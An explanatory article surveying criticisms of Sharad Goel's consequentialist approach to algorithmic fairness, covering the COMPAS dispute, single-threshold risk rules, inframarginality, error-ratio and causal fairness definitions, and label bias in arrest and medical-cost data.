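# Criticisms of Sharad Goel's consequentialist approach to algorithmic fairness

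## Goel's argument for judging algorithms by their consequences

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat groups of people justly. Judges, banks and doctors use such predictions to help decide whom to detain, lend to or screen for disease. A model gives each person a risk score, an estimate of the probability of an outcome such as rearrest or loan default, and someone acts on that score. Researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm. Many require some statistic, often the error rate, to be equal across groups such as races or genders.

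Sharad Goel, who was at Stanford University in 2017 and the Harvard Kennedy School by 2023, has argued with several teams of co-authors that these definitions make bad design rules. They think people should judge an algorithm by how the decisions it guides affect people: how many go to jail, how many crimes or illnesses the decisions prevent, and who bears the burdens. Philosophers call this view consequentialist. Goel and his co-authors reject the formal rules and instead rely on an accurate risk score, choosing decisions that maximize a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each possible result of a decision. Critics have attacked all of these points.

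### The COMPAS dispute

Goel and his co-authors developed much of the argument using data on COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts. COMPAS rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly for decisions about release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the ratings of about 7,200 Broward defendants with their records over the next two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

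Among people who did not have the outcome, the program flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk (the false positive rate). Among people who did have the outcome, it failed to flag 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants (the false negative rate). Its mistakes therefore tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones.

Northpointe answered that these were the wrong numbers, and that what mattered was how often a rating turns out to be right. By that standard, COMPAS treated the races about equally. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants with higher scores reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants with higher scores. ProPublica replied that this standard reflects the view of the judges who use COMPAS, and that the results look very different to a defendant whom COMPAS wrongly classified as a future criminal.

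*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected an error in ProPublica's data, which lowered the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error also distorted the predictive values, the kind of figure Northpointe appealed to, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Both standards sound reasonable, and in general no algorithm can meet both. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that equal predictive values and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ, a base rate being the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. Some algebra shows why. Write p for the base rate and PPV for the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Then:

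false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

About 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in ProPublica's tables reoffended. If PPV is 60% and the false negative rate is 35% in both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. With these base rates, equalizing the false positive rates would require PPV or the false negative rate to differ between the groups.

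Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required calibration, meaning that people with the same risk score have the outcome equally often whatever their group, and they required the score to match that frequency. They also required both groups to have the same average score among people who will have the outcome, and the same average score among people who will not. Scores can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

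The proof starts with calibration, which makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. That average is also p·x + (1 − p)·y, where x is the average score of people who have the outcome and y is the average score of those who do not. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, then p·x + (1 − p)·y = p must hold for two values of p. This is only possible if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

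Kleinberg and colleagues did not say which condition to give up. Many readers took the theorems to mean that society must sacrifice one good kind of fairness for another. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) concluded instead that the theorems mostly show conflicts between flawed measures, which matters little if nobody should design algorithms around those measures anyway.

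### The threshold rule

What should designers do instead? Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, who rewrote *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* in 2023 with Goel again among the authors, begin with the value of the decision. Let v(1) be the benefit of acting, compared with not acting, when the outcome would occur. Let v(0) be the same quantity when the outcome would not occur; it is usually negative, because the action was wasted. For a person with risk r, the expected benefit of acting is

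r·v(1) + (1 − r)·v(0)

As long as v(1) is larger than v(0), this is positive exactly when

r > v(0)/(v(0) − v(1))

If v(1) = 3 and v(0) = −1, the cutoff is −1/(−1 − 3), or 25%. Acting at a risk of 20% loses 0.2 units on average, and acting at 30% gains 0.2.

If detaining a defendant before trial does 1 unit of harm and preventing a violent crime is worth 4, then detaining a person who would have offended yields 3 and detaining anyone else yields −1. The risk cutoff for detention is the harm of detention divided by the value of the prevented crime, or 25%. In medicine, if early treatment of diabetes is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is above 2%.

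The inequality does not include group membership, so the best policy is a threshold rule, which takes the action for everyone whose risk exceeds a single cutoff. Goel and his co-authors also see a kind of equality in this rule, since everyone faces the same standard. But the derivation assumes that the scores are accurate, that the values are the same for everybody, that there is enough money to act in every case that warrants it, and that a decision about one person does not change the value of a decision about another. Because the algebra is sound, a critic of the rule must challenge either these assumptions or the idea of maximizing utility.

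### Why one cutoff produces unequal error rates

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 800 people have a 10% risk of committing a violent crime if released and 200 have a 50% risk. Group B has 500 people at each risk level. The risk scores are calibrated, because a score of 10% or 50% corresponds to the same risk in both groups. The court uses the 25% cutoff from above, so it detains everyone at 50% and releases everyone at 10%.

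| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 18% | 30% |
| Would not offend | 820 | 700 |
| Of these, detained | 100 | 250 |
| False positive rate | 12.2% | 35.7% |
| Would offend | 180 | 300 |
| Of these, released | 80 | 50 |
| False negative rate | 44.4% | 16.7% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk the same way, and the error rates differ because more of group B is above the cutoff. A reporter who saw only the error rates would conclude that the court is much harsher toward group B. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so they can differ even when everyone faces the same cutoff. This is called inframarginality, a term from economics. Whether a court applies one standard or two depends on how it treats people at the margin, near the cutoff, but an error rate averages over people who may be far from it.

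To equalize the false positive rates, the court could raise group A's rate to 35.7% by detaining about 214 people whose risk is 10%, at an expected loss of 0.6 units each. Or it could lower group B's rate to 12.2% by releasing about 329 of the 500 people whose risk is 50%, but group B's false negative rate would then rise from 16.7% to 71.5%. Equalizing both error rates requires a lottery. The best one detains about 135 low-risk people from group A and releases about 122 high-risk people from group B, which gives both groups a false positive rate of 27.0% and a false negative rate of 36.9%. Total utility falls from 700 units to about 497.

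The same pattern appears in real data. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey and applied a recommended screening cutoff of 1.5%. Among people without diabetes, the rule would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of White Americans. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a somewhat different sample from the same survey to calculate cutoffs that would equalize false negative rates instead. Doctors would have to screen White patients at a risk of 0.9% or higher, but Asian patients only at 2.5% or higher. It is hard to see whom this would help, since some White patients would take a test that isn't worthwhile for them and some Asian patients would miss one that is.

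Equal base rates would not remove the problem, because two groups with the same average risk can still differ in how widely risk is spread. Corbett-Davies and Goel also showed that a lower false positive rate can be a bad sign. They blurred the risk estimates for black defendants in the Broward data by lumping low-risk and high-risk people together. The false positive rates of the two races became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random. In another example, prosecutors start charging more black people with minor drug crimes, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because its denominator now includes more people, but the policy has arguably made black people worse off.

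Unequal error rates can arise under a single standard, but this does not show that any particular gap arose that way. A group's false positive rate may be higher because the group has a higher base rate or because it faces a lower cutoff, and Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that these two causes are hard to distinguish using error rates alone.

### Why calibration is not enough

Goel and his co-authors think a risk score needs to be calibrated, but unlike Northpointe, they don't make calibration the test of fairness. If a 7 means one thing for black defendants and another for white defendants, it is unclear in what sense the score measures risk. COMPAS is well calibrated by race, since 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. It is less well calibrated by gender. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who takes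 the scores at face value will be too hard on women. The usual fix is to let the model use gender, but that breaks another popular rule, which forbids algorithms to consider protected traits.

But a lender can still use a calibrated score to discriminate deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants. Within each ZIP code, black and white applicants default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes where defaults are common. The bank scores people by ZIP code alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, yet it can use them to refuse nearly every black applicant, including many whom a fuller model would have approved. Banks in the United States once used a similar practice, known as redlining.

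The same trick works in the two-group example. Suppose the court ignored everything it knew about individuals and gave each defendant the average risk of their group, 18% in A and 30% in B. Each score would match the actual frequency of crime. With the cutoff still at 25%, the court would detain all of group B, including 500 people whose risk is 10%, and release all of group A, including 200 people whose risk is 50%. A designer can cause the same effect through carelessness, by forgetting an important predictor. Goel and his co-authors therefore want to know what information went into a score and what the designer left out, which checking scores against outcomes cannot reveal.

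### How the position changed from 2017 to 2023

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, including Goel and the legal scholar Aziz Huq, made the narrowest version of the argument. They defined "immediate utility" as violent crime prevented minus the cost of detention, and proved that a single risk cutoff maximizes it. The best rule that also equalizes detention rates or false positive rates generally needs a different cutoff for each race. They then estimated the effects of such rules on 3,377 Broward defendants, with each rule detaining 30% of them. Equalizing false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of those detained would have been released under the single cutoff. For equal detention rates, the figures were 9% and 17%.

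Goel and his coauthors reported that the single cutoff also had a drawback. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers leaned toward the single cutoff partly because cutoffs that vary by race would likely face the strictest review that US courts apply. Still, they wrote that the best course in any given situation is unclear. They warned that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, that immediate utility leaves out long-term effects, and that a university, which chooses its students as a group, may have good reasons to depart from a single cutoff.

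A year later, Corbett-Davies and Goel drew broader advice from the result. Designers should estimate risk as accurately as they can, and decision makers should then treat similarly risky people similarly. They said this strategy, "while not universally applicable", would often fit policy goals. They listed substantial exceptions. Detention may harm some people more than others, such as single parents; a lender may not have enough capital for every qualified borrower; and the value of admitting one student may depend on who else gets in. They also named label bias, a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters, as perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. They asked policymakers to keep the estimate of risk separate from the choice of what to do about it, so that a legislature that wants a more lenient cutoff for parents, for example, can set one openly without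 changing the scores.

In the 2023 version, the single cutoff became a special case for decisions like diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on the goal and there is no budget constraint. For harder cases, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues imagine a college admissions committee with limited places. Every member wants a better-prepared and more diverse class, but they disagree about how much of one to trade for the other. An efficient policy may now use different cutoffs for different groups, and the paper does not say which efficient policy the committee should choose. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues remain just as critical of formal fairness definitions, and prove that several of these definitions typically lead to Pareto dominated policies, meaning that a feasible alternative is better by every set of preferences under consideration. In the same year, Chohlas-Wood and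 colleagues granted that one can defend a fairness constraint as an end in itself, provided one admits what it sacrifices, and suggested asking the public how to balance competing goals.

The 2018 and 2023 texts are both titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, so a critic who cites that title may mean either, and critics often target the earlier one. The version can affect how strong an objection is. The objection that a single cutoff ignores how detention harms different communities applies to the 2017 model. It applies less directly to the 2018 advice, which already allowed for the exception, and barely applies to the 2023 version. Doubts about the risk score, or about whether utility is the right thing to maximize, apply to all three.

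## Objections from error-rate parity and causal fairness

Goel and his co-authors reject rules that compare error rates across groups. They also reject causal rules, which depend on what would have happened if a decision, or a person's race, had been different. Both kinds of rule have defenders, but the most careful defense of comparing error rates does not require an algorithm to equalize them.

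### Hellman's argument for comparing errors

The law professor Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Northpointe wanted a high score to be right equally often for each race. That helps a judge know what to believe about a defendant. But fairness usually concerns what the judge does, and what the judge should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

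For example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby because the family found a bat in the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because wrongly convicting someone of a crime is much worse than wrongly making him pay damages.

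Unequal accuracy doesn't by itself show that a group is worse off, either. Hellman thinks that if an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, we can't tell whether it is unfair to men until we know whether the mistakes raise or lower their grades.

Hellman then observes that a decision maker can state a standard either as the level of confidence required to act or as a balance between the two kinds of error, as in William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If courts required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for white defendants but convicted black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, everyone would call it racial discrimination. Hellman thinks it would be equally discriminatory to apply Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants.

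She therefore divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate, and calls equal ratios "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone decided that wrongly flagging a black defendant is a much less serious mistake than wrongly flagging a white one.

But Hellman grants that this appearance is misleading because of inframarginality, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel. Blackstone's ratio is meant for people about whom a court has the same amount of evidence, while error rates cover everyone. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court would release far more of them than of 100 strong suspects, even under the same standard. The hypothetical court applied a single cutoff to both groups, yet its error ratio is 0.27 for group A and 2.1 for group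 B.

So the ratio can't prove that a court weighs errors differently by race. Hellman still thinks a gap is a reason to investigate, especially when society has mistreated one of the groups. Better data cost money, but the spending is more worthwhile when a gap shows that inaccurate data will seriously harm people in one group. She also sees the gap as a reason to hesitate before using even accurate data, because past injustice may have caused the difference in base rates.

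Her favored remedy is close to Goel's. She wants more accurate scores and would let the model consider race to get them. For instance, housing instability might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people, and a model that includes race could use housing instability only where it improves the prediction.

They disagree more about whose interests count. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most violent crime happens within communities, so an overly lenient cutoff for black defendants would mostly endanger other black people. Aziz Huq, Goel's co-author on the 2017 paper, has argued separately that the test should be whether an algorithm helps or harms a minority group as a whole, including crime victims. Hellman replies that the right comparison is between the black and white people the algorithm scores. In her view, safer streets for some black people don't make up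 for unfair treatment of others. A consequentialist will struggle to see why the comparison should exclude crime victims.

### Philosophers who defend calibration or equal care

Some philosophers think error rates have even less to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the chance off each coin and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in, so it seems perfectly fair.

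Suppose the first room has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, and the second has 10 coins at 60% and 10 at 40%. The expected number of heads is 10 in each room. But the false positive rate is about 30% and the false negative rate about 10% in the first room, while both are about 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. Of the statistical criteria he considers, the example leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement. Robert Long similarly argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, also from 2021, that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant.

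These arguments support Goel's case against requiring equal error rates. They don't show that calibration is enough, and the example of the bank that scores applicants by ZIP code is a good reason to think it isn't. They also don't refute Hellman's weaker claim. In the coin example, the number on each coin is exactly right and isn't the result of anyone being mistreated. Hellman wants an investigation because we often can't assume either of these things about arrest records.

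In *Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness lies in the decision maker's attitude. A fair decision maker cares equally about people from different groups, and the cutoffs show how much the decision maker cares. A judge who will jail black defendants on weaker evidence than white defendants shows less concern for the harm of wrongly jailing black defendants. Like Goel's early papers, this view favors a single cutoff, but on the basis of equal concern rather than results. The two approaches therefore differ in cases like college admissions, where the 2023 version of Goel's argument allows different cutoffs for different groups if they lead to a better class. Someone who judges fairness by equal concern would first want to know why the college applies a different standard to each group.

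### Diagnostic or constraint?

Hellman treats a gap in error rates as a sign that something may be wrong, which is a weaker position than requiring the designer to close the gap. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, where they use such metrics to raise questions about a system, not as conditions that make it fair. Some people do want to require equal error rates across groups. A 2019 Idaho bill would have done so for pretrial risk algorithms, but that requirement never became law.

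In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel rejected both uses, writing that formal fairness definitions are often "ill-suited either as diagnostics or as design constraints". This conflicts with the conclusion of Hellman's article, which appeared two years later.

Hardt and others argued in 2016 that requiring equal false positive rates would give designers an incentive to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel checked whether predictions for that group were really worse in the Broward County data. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Their model's AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the much higher false positive rate for black defendants was not a sign of poor information about them.

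This is a good reason not to infer one particular diagnosis from a gap. It is a weaker reply to Hellman, who mainly worries that the arrest records are biased. AUC can't show whether they are, because it is calculated on the assumption that the same records are correct.

### The hospital case

The best example of a parity constraint doing harm comes from the 2023 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They used data modeled on the records of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients at an academic hospital. The hospital runs a program for patients with complex medical needs, and the researchers assumed it could enroll 2% of all the patients, or about 1,000 people. Their algorithm predicted which patients would be in the most expensive tenth.

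They compared a rule that enrolls the patients most likely to have high costs with a rule that also equalizes false negative rates.

| | Highest predicted cost | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients enrolled | 758 | 747 |
| Black patients enrolled | 205 | 113 |

The constraint cut Black enrollment by 45% and slightly reduced the number of high-cost patients enrolled. Black patients in the data were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of high-cost patients among them than among White patients. To equalize these shares, the hospital had to raise the enrollment threshold for Black patients and lower it for White patients.

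One could respond that the hospital should equalize error rates only when the gap hurts a disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested this on women aged 25 to 34, among whom Black patients had lower costs and higher error rates. In this group, equalizing either error rate enrolled more Black patients than the unconstrained rule did. But many other policies would have too, and they see no reason to choose the one that happens to equalize an error rate. They think the hospital should decide directly how much it values enrolling more Black patients compared with enrolling more high-cost patients.

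This is a strong argument against parity as a constraint. It also shows how a diagnostic can mislead, though it doesn't refute Hellman's diagnostic claim, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues didn't present it as a reply to her. Medical cost was a poor stand-in for medical need, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with similar predicted costs. An auditor comparing false negative rates under the unconstrained rule couldn't have seen this, because the rates would have been calculated from the same cost data. The auditor would have found that the rule missed more of the high-cost White patients, and might have concluded that Black patients had no grounds for complaint. Hellman's advice would have worked if the gap had prompted the auditor to question the data anyway, but nothing about the gap suggested that the cost data was the problem.

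### Causal definitions of fairness

Error rates compare decisions with recorded outcomes, while causal definitions of fairness compare the actual world with one in which something was different. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022), which Goel co-wrote, sorts these definitions into two families and applies them to a hypothetical college that can't admit everyone.

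The rules in the first family depend on what would happen if the college made a different decision. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of applicants from each race among those who would graduate if admitted, and to do the same among those who would not. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same for each race.

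Definitions in the second family concern what would have happened if a person's race had been different. In the example, race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation for college and their score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and the test score. Counterfactual fairness requires applicants with a given race and score to have the same chance of admission as they would have had if they had belonged to another race, including any resulting change in their educational opportunities and score.

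Path-specific fairness rules out only some of the ways race can affect a decision. A college might accept race affecting admission through preparation, but not through access to test coaching. The criterion would then require that an applicant's chance of admission stay the same if their race were changed and the change affected their test score through access to coaching, with preparation held fixed.

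### Why causally fair policies are usually Pareto dominated

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants of two races, one of which had fewer educational opportunities. For every causal definition of fairness they tested, some other policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. The causally fair policy was therefore Pareto dominated, at least for a committee whose members all want more graduates and don't object to diversity.

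They then proved that this is nearly always true of counterfactual equalized odds, path-specific fairness, and other definitions. "Nearly always" here means that exceptions exist, but a population of applicants picked at random has zero probability of being one.

The intuition is that an efficient college has too few cutoffs to meet every condition. It takes the strongest applicants in each group first, so with two groups it sets two cutoffs. It must fill its places and admit the same share of each group's applicants who would graduate, which generally fixes both cutoffs. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires it to admit the same share of each group's applicants who would not graduate, and it could do this only by coincidence. The same reasoning applies to the ordinary, noncausal rule that equalizes both false positive and false negative rates.

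This argument doesn't apply to a rule that equalizes only false positive rates. It adds just one condition to the limit on places, so two cutoffs can sometimes satisfy both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no alternative dominates. Counterfactual predictive parity also adds just one condition, but they prove that it leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including their admissions example.

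The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the applicants within each group in the same way and judges a policy by whom it admits. This leaves out the preferences of someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for test coaching to affect admission. That person can accept the mathematics and still choose the dominated policy, knowing that it means fewer graduates and less diversity. Goel and his co-authors can reply that many advocates of these rules want to help disadvantaged applicants, and the theorem is a serious problem for anyone with that goal. But the theorem doesn't show how large the loss will be, and a small loss might be worth accepting for a fairer process.

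### How one rule leads to a lottery

If path-specific fairness must hold separately for every combination of race and test score, a college may have to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

To see why, suppose the applicant most likely to be admitted has a 90% chance of admission. Under the rule, this must equal the average chance of all the people this applicant might have been as a member of the other race. If changing the applicant's race could have led to any test score, that average includes every kind of applicant of the other race. None of them has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if they all have a chance of exactly 90%. The chance of anyone else in the first applicant's group must also equal an average over the other race, so it is 90% too. Every applicant therefore has a 90% chance, whatever their score. If the college has room for only a quarter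 of its applicants, the best it can do under this rule is to give everyone a 25% chance.

This argument depends on particular conditions. If a change of race always moved the test score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the rule with two cutoffs 50 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are unusual, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways. If the college also knew something that race doesn't affect, such as age in their example, it could vary the chance of admission by age, but still not by test score. Some versions of path-specific fairness avoid this result by comparing broader classes of applicants, but the policies that satisfy them are still typically Pareto dominated.

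Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim are more optimistic about causal rules. In their 2024 paper *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, they measure how much accuracy a model loses when its designer removes the influence of race along one causal path at a time. They show that the total loss is the sum of the losses from the separate paths, and they compare each loss with the resulting reduction in group disparity. A college might learn that it can remove the effect of test coaching with little loss of accuracy, while removing the effect of preparation would make its predictions much worse.

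This argument concerns the general conflict between fairness and accuracy, and it doesn't refute the theorem that Goel co-wrote. Plečko and Bareinboim measure errors in prediction, not the value of the decisions, and a policy that removes a causal path with little loss of accuracy could still be Pareto dominated. But their method makes causal fairness look less like an all-or-nothing choice. It also shows openly how much each constraint increases prediction error, which is much of what Goel asks for.

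### Can a model switch someone's race?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, and the philosopher Lily Hu object to causal rules for a different reason. Kohler-Hausmann made the case about race in a 2019 article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, and the two developed a similar argument about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* the following year. A causal model treats race as a trait that can be changed while other things stay fixed. They argue that social categories don't work this way. Segregated neighborhoods and unequal schools, for example, are part of what makes race the social category it is, not just later effects of a trait people would have had anyway. If so, it is unclear what it means to ask how an applicant would have done with a different race but the same preparation.

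Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote that cites Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They suggest that researchers can sometimes avoid it by changing how a decision maker perceives someone's race, for example by changing the name on a job application. This makes sense for an employer reading a résumé, but it helps much less with path-specific fairness in admissions, where race is assumed to have affected an applicant's schooling years before the college saw the application.

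The objection is more damaging to the causal rules than to Goel, who uses the idea of switching race mainly to show the consequences of those rules. It also doesn't apply to the first family of causal definitions. Counterfactual equalized odds depends on what would happen if the college admitted someone it might otherwise reject, and a college can actually do that.

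## Objections that risk scores carry forward biased data and past injustice

Goel's alternative to formal fairness rules depends on a good risk score, and many critics doubt that the available data can produce one. Some say the data are wrong, because courts and hospitals record something other than what they care about. Others say that even accurate data would record the effects of injustice, and that acting on those effects makes the injustice worse. Better measurement could address the first objection but not the second.

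### When arrests stand in for crime

Suppose 60% of the defendants in each of two groups would commit a crime if released. Police make an arrest for one third of the offenses in the first group and half in the second. A model trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 20% for the first group and 30% for the second. These scores are calibrated, since arrests occur at those rates. But with a cutoff of 25%, the court releases everyone in the first group and detains everyone in the second, although the two groups are equally dangerous.

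Checking the scores against arrest records alone won't reveal this label bias, because the records also fit another explanation. If police made an arrest for half of all offenses in both groups, the same arrest figures would mean that 40% of one group and 60% of the other offend.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use seemed fairly even across the city, but the police records came mostly from poorer neighborhoods with many nonwhite residents. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a program that tells police where to patrol, on those records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Extra patrols would find more crime in the same places,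 skewing the next predictions further. The study predates Goel's papers on fairness and concerns places, not individual defendants, but courts' risk scores are built from the same kind of records.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, direct this objection at Goel's papers by name. They argue that the "cost of fairness" means little when researchers measure it against biased records. When they constrained a model built on COMPAS data to rate Black and non-Black people as high risk about equally often, its accuracy fell by about 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that the model only got worse at predicting a distorted outcome, and that the constraint may even have corrected the distortion.

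In the arrest example they would be right, because a rule requiring equal detention rates would treat two equally dangerous groups alike. But if the true offending rates were 40% and 60%, the same rule would treat a real difference as an error. A parity constraint corrects a biased label only if the designer already knows roughly what an unbiased label would show. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also tested their models on ProPublica's follow-up data, but those data count new arrests, so the test can't show which model predicts crime better.

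### Predicting violent arrests

Corbett-Davies and colleagues agree that heavier policing can distort arrest records. One remedy they propose is to predict arrests for violent crime and leave out drug crime, where the evidence of racial bias is strong. They cite research showing that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence is similar to that found in victims' reports and in surveys that ask people about their own offending. Goel's 2017 estimates of the cost of fairness concerned violent crime, so the objection about biased drug arrests applies less to them.

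Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined violent crimes reported to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They included only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. These are the shares of incidents that led to an arrest:

| Crime | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
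| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

This gap is the reverse of the one in drug arrests. If these figures are right, a model trained on robbery arrests will tend to understate the risk of Black offenders compared with White offenders. This weakens the claim that scores for violent crime are too harsh on Black defendants, but it doesn't show that arrests for violent crime measure violence accurately.

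Much of the gap comes from geography. About half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by White offenders. Police made an arrest in 26% of the Memphis cases and 54% of those in the Nashville area, but within each city they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A model trained on statewide arrests could therefore underestimate risk in Memphis because enforcement there is weak. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. They also warn that scores based on arrests can severely underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders, since most reported rapes don't lead to an arrest.

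The evidence on whether race affects arrest isn't settled. In one set of statistical models, the apparent effect of an offender's race changed with the sample of crimes, and sometimes reversed. A study by Lantz and Wenger looked at crimes that Black and White people committed together and found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders.

Predicting arrests for violent crime probably avoids the worst racial bias in drug arrests, but a court still can't check how much bias remains in an individual's score. Victim surveys are a useful outside check because they don't depend on the police. But they describe offenders as a group and can't show whether a particular defendant committed a crime after release, so nobody can train or test an individual risk score on them.

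### Medical cost and medical need

Hospitals are in a better position because they can observe something close to the outcome they care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

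They also compared several labels and found that the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large when a model predicted chronic conditions as when it predicted total cost. They recommended changing the label, a remedy that Goel and his co-authors endorse.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't think the number of chronic conditions is the ideal label either, since the program should enroll the people it would help most. In the hospital data they used to test equal error rates, the estimated benefit of enrolling had a correlation of only 0.05 with the patient's current number of chronic conditions.

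Comparing labels works fairly well here because doctors can diagnose chronic conditions, although people with poor access to care may go undiagnosed. It is less informative in criminal justice, where arrests, charges and convictions usually all begin with the police. Models trained on each of these labels may give similar results only because they share the same bias.

### Dropping a misleading predictor

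A designer who has no better label can still choose which predictors to use. Goel earlier advised using all the relevant information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that doing so can make a risk score worse when the label is biased.

Suppose two people have two past arrests each, but police make an arrest for a third of offenses in the first person's neighborhood and for half in the second's. The first person has probably committed about six offenses and the second about four. The second person is therefore probably less likely to commit another crime, but may be more likely to be arrested again because the neighborhood is more heavily policed. A model that uses neighborhood as an input can predict arrests better but crime worse.

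To state this generally, let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the label, X the predictors already in the model, and Z an extra predictor. Let Ŷ be the prediction of Y′ using both X and Z. Adding Z changes the expected squared error in predicting Y by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together measure how much adding Z improves predictions of the label, and this amount is never negative. Adding Z therefore helps with the real outcome only if the new predictions track that outcome closely enough to outweigh this amount. When the prediction is linear in Z, the designer should drop Z if, among people with the same X, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the real outcome in the other. The same applies if Z improves prediction of the label but is uncorrelated with the real outcome.

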